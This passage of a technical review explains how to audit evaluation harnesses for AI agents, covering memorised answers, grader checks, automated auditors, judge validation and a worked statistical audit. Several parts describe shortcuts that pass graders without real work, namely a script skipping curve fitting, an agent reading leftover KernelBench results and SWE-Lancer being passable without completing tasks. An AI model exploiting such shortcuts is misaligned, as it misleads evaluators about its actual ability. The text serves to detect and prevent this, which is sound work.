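Freezing the documents doesn't remove what a model already knows. In the experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues on search tools that refuse, the two strongest Claude models answered 39% of the questions correctly even though the collection no longer contained the answers. If an agent can answer a share m of the questions from memory with either access structure, then

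measured gap = (1 − m) × gap on the questions that need the documents

With m at 0.39, a 10-point difference on the questions that need the documents appears as about 6 points overall. Evaluators can estimate m with closed-book runs, but they have to repeat the runs for each model because newer models may have learned more of the answers. *MagTrace* reports closed-book, single-search and full-agent scores for each of its models.

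Outdated documents can also make a correct answer look wrong. If a frozen page names the holder of a record that someone has since broken, a recent model may give the new holder's name from memory and be marked wrong. Asking about a stated date avoids this problem. Another solution is to invent the documents, as *Ground Truth First* does with conversations by fictional users. No model can have memorised these conversations, but they are tidier than those of real people.

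### Collections built around the questions

Every document in BrowseComp-Plus is there because a person or system found it while looking for answers to the benchmark's questions. The 830 questions are also limited to those for which o3 and the annotators could assemble evidence from pages that were still available. BrowseComp-Plus therefore probably under-represents questions that depend on obscure or short-lived pages, although finding such pages is part of what the original BrowseComp tests.

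*Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) describes a more direct form of this bias. Its agents can search the titles and abstracts of 3.16 million papers, but the full text of only 7,703. The researchers built the full-text collection using their knowledge of the target papers, so an agent that searches full text is more likely to come across a target. They acknowledge that this can affect the rankings and the agent's access to evidence.

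To test whether their collection was too small, Chen and colleagues added general web pages until it held 9.8 million documents, about 98 times the original number. Qwen3-32B's score with vector search fell from 10.4% to 7.1%, while its score with BM25 rose from 3.5% to 5.4%. BM25 may have improved because a larger collection gives a better estimate of which words are rare. Chen and colleagues conclude that enlarging the collection doesn't change the ranking of the search tools. But vector search's advantage for Qwen3-32B shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7, which is small enough to be noise. The two agents they tested were also the weakest in the study, so the test doesn't show how a larger collection would affect a strong agent.

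*CORE* (2026) uses two larger collections that avoid some of the circularity. One matches BrowseComp-Plus questions to ClimbMix, a web collection of 400 billion tokens that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The other pairs BrowseComp-derived questions with 6.1 million Wikipedia pages. But they have far fewer questions, 57 for ClimbMix and 232 for Wikipedia. For an agent that answers half the questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points with 57 questions and 6 with 232, compared with 3 for BrowseComp-Plus's 830. ClimbMix is therefore better for checking that a large effect holds in a realistic collection than for ranking similar agents.

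### Dated snapshots of the web

A frozen collection also leaves out much of what makes the live web difficult, such as blocked pages, broken links and sites that require a login, so an agent gets no credit for handling these well. Dated snapshots are a compromise in which a search service returns pages as they were on a chosen day.

The search company Perplexity offers a service of this kind called Time Machine, which can go back up to 365 days. According to AI in Testing Daily's *Freezing Search, Agent Discovery, and Data Retention* (2026), Perplexity tested it on questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Agents scored 0.94 with the live web and 0.77 with the snapshots, probably because the live web already reported how some of the events had turned out. If so, the snapshot score is the better measure of forecasting.

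Perplexity's automated checks found later information in fewer than 0.5% of cases. If 0.5% of pages contain later information, independently of one another, an agent that reads 50 pages still has a 22% chance of seeing at least one of them. A snapshot date also doesn't guarantee that the ranking stays the same, because the company could change its search algorithm without changing the stored pages. Researchers who hold their own copy of a collection and its index can rule this out.

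The same newsletter suggests comparing a fixed-date regression test with a live run. If the live score falls while the snapshot score stays the same, the web or the live search service has probably changed rather than the agent.

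## How to audit an evaluation harness

An audit tests the harness rather than the agent. The auditor runs the harness on work whose correct score is known, checks its parts against their documentation, and compares some of its verdicts with human judgement. The table lists seven checks in a practical order, so that experts aren't paid to label runs of an impossible task.

| Check | Fault it detects | Cost | What it misses |
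|---|---|---|---|
| Run the reference solution and an agent that does nothing | Tasks nobody can pass, and tasks anybody can | Some computing, few or no model calls | Correct work that differs from the reference, and plausible wrong work |
| Count the runs the grader actually graded | Crashed or skipped runs scored as failures | A short script | Runs graded wrongly |
| Test tools against their descriptions | Tools that report changes they did not make | Engineering time for each tool | Faults that no test call triggers |
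| Label a sample of runs from every compared agent | Grading errors that favour one agent | Expert time | Small biases |
| Pin versions, and publish the differences after a re-grade | Drift and changes in grading | Storage and some computing | Faults present from the start |
| Repeat the runs | Leads that are only noise | A full evaluation each time | Bias, which repeats as well |
| Read a sample of trajectories | Copied answers, missing files, misleading errors | Reading time | Rare behaviour |

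### Submissions with a known score

*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) includes control submissions in its quality checks for a benchmark's grading criteria. The simplest controls are the reference solution and the do-nothing agent, but a plausible shortcut is often a harder test of the grader.

The AI platform Hugging Face published a guide to building evaluations in November 2026. PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary, describes the guide's worked example, in which a physics laboratory wants an agent to analyse light spectra from graphene. The agent should fit a curve to each peak and calculate a ratio that indicates defects in the material. The guide includes a script that skips the fitting and reads off the height of each peak. The script got the expected ratio on all eight tasks, so a grader that checked only the ratio would have given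 it full marks. The guide then adds a check on the fitted values for each peak.

Auditors can also plant errors in correct work to check whether the scorer catches them. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) reports that its scorer caught all 48 planted errors and passed all 48 unchanged controls. A perfect result on 48 cases is compatible with a miss rate of about 6%, and it applies only to the kinds of error the researchers planted. The researchers also simulated operational failures to check that the scorer would record "unknown" when it could not tell whether the agent had succeeded.

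A program or an agent that searches for ways to pass a grader without doing the task can find shortcuts that the auditor did not think of.

### Ungraded runs, versions and trajectories

Harnesses can give ungraded runs their own status to prevent the error that deprived HAL's Generalist agent of many of its successes. *Roller* (2026), a program for collecting agent trajectories, records a run as unscored if the grader crashes, times out or returns no score. One of its options then reruns both the agent and the grader. The new score comes from a new attempt, so evaluators who use this option should report how many runs they repeated.

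*Context2Agent Bench* (2026) attributes each failure by checking possible causes in a fixed order. It attributes a failure to the harness if the container timed out, the grader malfunctioned or the model's provider stalled for more than 90 seconds, even if something else also went wrong. This kind of rule stops evaluators from deciding case by case which failures to excuse, but they should still report the number of excluded runs alongside the score.

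Version numbers help only if evaluators keep results from different versions apart. *WingBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, keeps the original records, separates corrections to the documentation from changes to the evaluator, and reports results for each version separately. After a re-grade, evaluators could also publish a list of the verdicts that changed, sorted by agent. The list would show if a change helped one agent and hurt another, which an average can hide.

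The logs need enough detail to reconstruct a failure. The harness in *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026) at first recorded each tool call and its arguments. A later version also recorded what the tool returned, so researchers can replay a failure and calculate where it began.

Reading trajectories can change how an auditor interprets a score. In the graphene example, the open model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 of its runs. PyTorchKR reports that 11 of these produced no results file and only two fitted the peaks wrongly. Someone who saw only the score might conclude that the model was bad at fitting curves.

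The number of trajectories to read depends on how rare a problem the auditor wants to find. A random sample of 59 trajectories has a 95% chance of including at least one example of behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs. For behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, the auditor needs a sample of 299 to have the same chance.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues studied 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of faults to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. The ten items on task validity include checks on whether the harness clears all data left by the previous task and whether agents can access the correct answers. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, failed here because it left correct results in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them.

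Another item is to check pilot runs for unusual results. If agents repeatedly fail easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on difficult ones, the difficult tasks may have a shortcut. The items on outcome validity depend on the type of grader. If the grader is a judge, for example, the evaluator should have evidence of its accuracy, consistency and agreement with people.

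Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer without completing any tasks, and weak tests inflated scores on KernelBench by 31 percentage points. They also used the checklist during the development of CVE-Bench, which reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 points.

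The checklist gives one point for each item a benchmark satisfies, even though one fault can make a benchmark worthless, as in SWE-Lancer, and another can have little effect. The total is therefore a poor guide to how wrong the scores are. Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to decide where to look, then ran separate experiments to measure how much the faults mattered. An auditor who only fills in the checklist does not measure this, and may accept a false claim in the documentation, as happened with tau-bench's answer keys.

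### Automated auditors

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi et al., 2026) presents Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), which uses agents to inspect benchmark tasks. One agent downloads a benchmark and organises its files. A second agent reads each task's instructions, environment and tests, and in another mode also reads recorded trajectories and test results. For each suspected fault, the second agent reports a severity rating, the supporting files, an explanation and a suggested repair.

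The table shows how well ABA and a similar tool, BenchGuard, found faults that people had already identified. Both used Claude Opus 4.6. The figures in brackets include partial matches.

| Benchmark | Tool | Known faults found | Findings that matched a known fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | ABA | 67% (81%) | 58% (71%) |
| BixBench | ABA | 63% (79%) | 50% (71%) |
| BixBench | BenchGuard | 54% (79%) | 39% (68%) |
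| ScienceAgentBench | ABA | 83% (92%) | 41% (52%) |
| ScienceAgentBench | BenchGuard | 83% (92%) | not given (58%) |

The results do not show that either tool is better. On BixBench, for example, the 8-point difference in known faults found comes from two faults out of 24. The last column probably understates both tools' precision, because a finding can be correct without being on the list of known faults. Wang and colleagues checked 11 of ABA's findings on Terminal-Bench tasks that the maintainers had not repaired, and judged eight fully correct. Even so, a maintainer who accepted every finding without checking would change many sound tasks. The workflow that Terminal-Bench's maintainers later used had a similar precision, at 57%.

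Wang and colleagues also ran ABA on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged a major fault in 25.7% of them. The share was 14.1% for coding, 20.6% for tool use and 42.2% for safety. Nobody has confirmed most of these flags. If 60% of the flagged tasks had a major fault, the overall share would fall to about 15%, but faults that ABA missed would raise it. The survey is therefore more useful for choosing which tasks to inspect than for estimating how many are broken.

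Removing flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Part of the increase may come from dropping hard tasks.

A third tool, COBA, compares four parts of each task: the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. It uses fixed rules and a language model to look for contradictions between them. *AgentSuite*, the platform that includes COBA, reports that COBA's findings closely match those of expert reviewers. This method suits faults such as a test that requires an unstated detail. It is less suited to mistakes that affect the whole task, because if the task's writer misunderstood a policy, the request, answer and scoring rules may all agree.

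### Checking a judge before using it

Norman and colleagues propose a minimum protocol for validating a judge:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or a similar statistic alongside raw agreement with people.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and measure the preference for one position.
3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times at temperature 0, without reusing stored replies.
4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on objectively correct answers.
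5. If the judge's reliability is above 0.95, check that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

The last step would have exposed two of the 16 judges for which Norman and colleagues measured both quantities. A position bias limit of 0.10 is generous, since a judge at that limit chooses one position 60% of the time. Evaluators should also report the share of verdicts that change when the order of the answers is reversed. The median share was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench.

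The protocol needs some changes for agents. If a judge grades one run at a time, an auditor can't swap the order of the runs, but can test the judge by making harmless changes to the run, as Dev and colleagues did. The fourth step tests the judge on short answers, and a judge that does well on those may not do well on long trajectories, so labels on runs from the evaluation itself are better evidence.

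No step compares the judge's errors between agents, which is a larger gap. GPT-6 Sol, which reversed a nine-point difference on tau-bench, could pass all five steps and still grade one agent's habits too harshly. Evaluators therefore also need the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates for each agent they compare. Hosted judges can change without notice, so it makes sense to keep the labelled runs and regrade them with the judge before each new evaluation.

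### What benchmark papers disclose

An outside auditor can do little without knowing what the evaluator ran. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for the same model differed by about 10 points. Moghadasi and Ghaderi spent an afternoon reading and still couldn't tell which to cite. The reports had used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had changed in the meantime.

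They then scored the original papers for eight agent benchmarks and four static ones, in which a model only answers questions or writes short programs. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 for each type of information.

| Information | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks used and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools, limits and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
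| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Counts of different kinds of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Leaving out the second row, which applies only to agents, would reduce the agent benchmarks' average slightly, to 0.36, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the row lowers it. The cost row is less reliable, because MBPP, a static benchmark, got full marks for reporting training compute, while SWE-bench got 0 even though its paper reports it too. With both rows removed, the agent benchmarks still average less than the static ones, 0.48 against 0.71.

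One auditor scored each paper in a single pass, using only the abstract and code repository for two of the agent benchmarks. The scores describe the papers that introduced these benchmarks, not the many later papers that use them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and a low score doesn't mean the experiments were careless.

None of the eight agent papers identified its environment by a digest, a code calculated from the exact contents of a container. Some instead gave a tag, a name that the owner can later attach to different software. Two researchers who follow the same instructions a year apart may therefore run different environments.

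Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend that the harness automatically write a file for each result, listing versions, settings, limits, the date, costs and types of failure. Their additions to two existing agent programs take about 30 lines of code each. The sample file has no entry for runs that the grader skipped, but the faults in HAL's scores are a good reason to add one.

OpenAI advises outside evaluators to match the harness to their claim. If they want to show what a system can do at its best, OpenAI says they should use the strongest credible scaffold, tools and budget, and report the tokens, cost and time. Steunebrink recommends results that help diagnose failures, rather than only an average score. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of benchmarks for agents that program robots, found that most of them leave out at least one of cost, variation between runs, the judge's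 error rate, and whether the agent can see the judge.

### A five-point claim and 100 labels

Suppose a study claims that an agent scores 5 points higher with search tool A than with search tool B. The agent answered 800 questions once with each tool, using the same frozen corpus, and a judge graded the answers. An auditor can collect up to 100 human labels, each of which settles whether one answer is correct.

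| Judge's verdicts | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both answers correct | 340 |
| Only the answer with A correct | 140 |
| Only the answer with B correct | 100 |
| Both answers wrong | 220 |

The judge accepted 480 answers with A and 440 with B, a gap of 40 questions or 5 percentage points. McNemar's chi-square is 40²/240, or 6.7, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 1.2 to 8.8 points. If the judge's verdicts are correct, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

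The auditor should start with the checks that need no labels, to confirm that only the search tool differed and that every run finished. Suppose tool B timed out on 40 questions and the harness recorded all 40 as failures. At B's success rate on the other 760 questions, about 23 of the 40 would have been successes, so the timeouts would account for more than half of the gap.

If the claim still holds, the simplest next step is to label both answers to 50 randomly chosen questions. This gives an unbiased but very imprecise estimate. If the true outcomes differ on 30% of questions, the margin of error is about 15 points either way. Combining the labels with the judge's verdicts would reduce it to about 13 points, even with the best gain that Li measured for comparisons. Either margin is too wide to distinguish a 5-point gap from chance.

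A better use of 100 labels is to test the 240 questions on which the verdicts differ, because the judge's 5-point gap comes entirely from them. The auditor picks 25 of A's 140 wins and 25 of B's 100 wins at random and has both answers to each question labelled. The labellers should not know what the judge decided or which tool produced an answer, so the auditor should also remove file names and other signs of the tool where this does not change the answer's meaning.

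Each question scores 1 if the labels confirm the win, 0 if both answers turn out to be correct or both wrong, and −1 if the other tool should have won. With a as the average for A's wins and b as the average for B's wins,

corrected gap = (140 × a − 100 × b) / 800

The table shows some possible results, assuming that no win is reversed.

| A's wins confirmed (of 25) | B's wins confirmed (of 25) | Corrected gap (points) | 95% interval |
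|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | +4.4 | 1.7 to 7.1 |
| 22 | 25 | +2.9 | 0.7 to 5.1 |
| 21 | 25 | +2.2 | −0.3 to 4.7 |
| 17 | 25 | −0.6 | −3.8 to 2.6 |

Before labelling, the auditor should decide what result would overturn the claim. If the labels confirm all 25 of B's wins but 21 or fewer of A's, the study would no longer show that A is better. With 17 or fewer, the estimate would favour B. The most likely reason would be that the judge rejected correct answers from B because of their format, and the labelled examples would show whether it did.

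These intervals cover only the uncertainty from labelling a sample of the 240 questions. For a claim about similar questions in general, the original margin of 3.8 points also applies. For the first row, the combined margin is roughly √(2.7² + 3.8²), or 4.7 points, which is larger than the corrected gap of 4.4. A hundred labels can therefore overturn the claim, but even a good result may not confirm it for new questions.

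The plan also leaves out the 560 questions on which the verdicts agree. If the judge rejects B's format, some questions that only B answered correctly will be among the 220 apparent double failures, and the corrected gap will still favour A too much. A net total of 40 such questions, or about 7% of the 560, would erase the original lead. To rule this out, the auditor would have to check at least 42 more questions, which takes 84 labels, and find no errors. If the stored answers are short, the auditor can at least use a program to find rejected answers that contain the stored answer, and then read those.

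### Who checks the auditor

Human labels can be wrong too, so a second person should relabel a random sample of the answers without seeing the first labels. If the auditor rechecks only the labels that contradict the judge, corrections can only raise the measured agreement with the judge.

Wang and colleagues compared two automated auditors, ABA and BenchGuard, using a judge to decide whether each finding matched a known fault. The judge's mistakes would change the measured precision and recall of both tools. Planting faults avoids this problem because whoever plants them knows exactly what is wrong, but planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Bellibatlu and colleagues built a checker for tools that caught only a quarter of the planted faults it could score.

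An audit can also become circular. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes an agent that builds benchmarks from a software team's past code changes and repairs each one until certain models rank in the expected order. The paper acknowledges that a benchmark could pass because of those models' quirks, so it also tests whether the benchmark ranks other configurations correctly. Without such a test, the expected ranking can't count as evidence that the audit worked, because it is partly an input to the audit.

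Independent repetition is the best check, but it is rare. PyTorchKR cites a study in which 98.2% of pairings of a model and a benchmark had a score from only one source. Private tests make repetition harder. Including tests with withheld answers, they account for 60% of an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis released in October 2026. Keeping questions secret reduces the risk that models will memorise them, but it also prevents outsiders from finding errors in the answer keys. The Hugging Face guide recommends publishing the harness, the grading method and the reasons behind the task design, even if the questions need to be protected.

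### What a small team can afford

*Benchmark Factory* notes that teams often skip checking a benchmark by hand because it takes too many resources. But some checks take so few resources that almost anyone can run them. Kim's test of DeepSWE's reference solutions cost less than a dollar, and counting ungraded runs requires only a short script.

According to Rogge (2026), in *Evaluating agents entirely on the Hub*, a large agent evaluation usually takes a workstation, several paid model accounts and a laptop left running for a day. Rogge moved the whole process to Hugging Face's servers, which removes the need for the equipment, though the evaluator still has to pay for computing.

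*How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) recommends starting with existing tasks and tools so that a team can focus on expertise and validation. The graphene example began with a public Terminal-Bench task and used eight artificial spectra, with three runs of each. That is too little data to rank similar models, but it was enough to reveal a weak grader and a model that often failed to save its results.

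A team that can't pay for labels can still publish the agents' answers and the verdict on each one. Another group could then do the 100-label audit without rerunning either agent.
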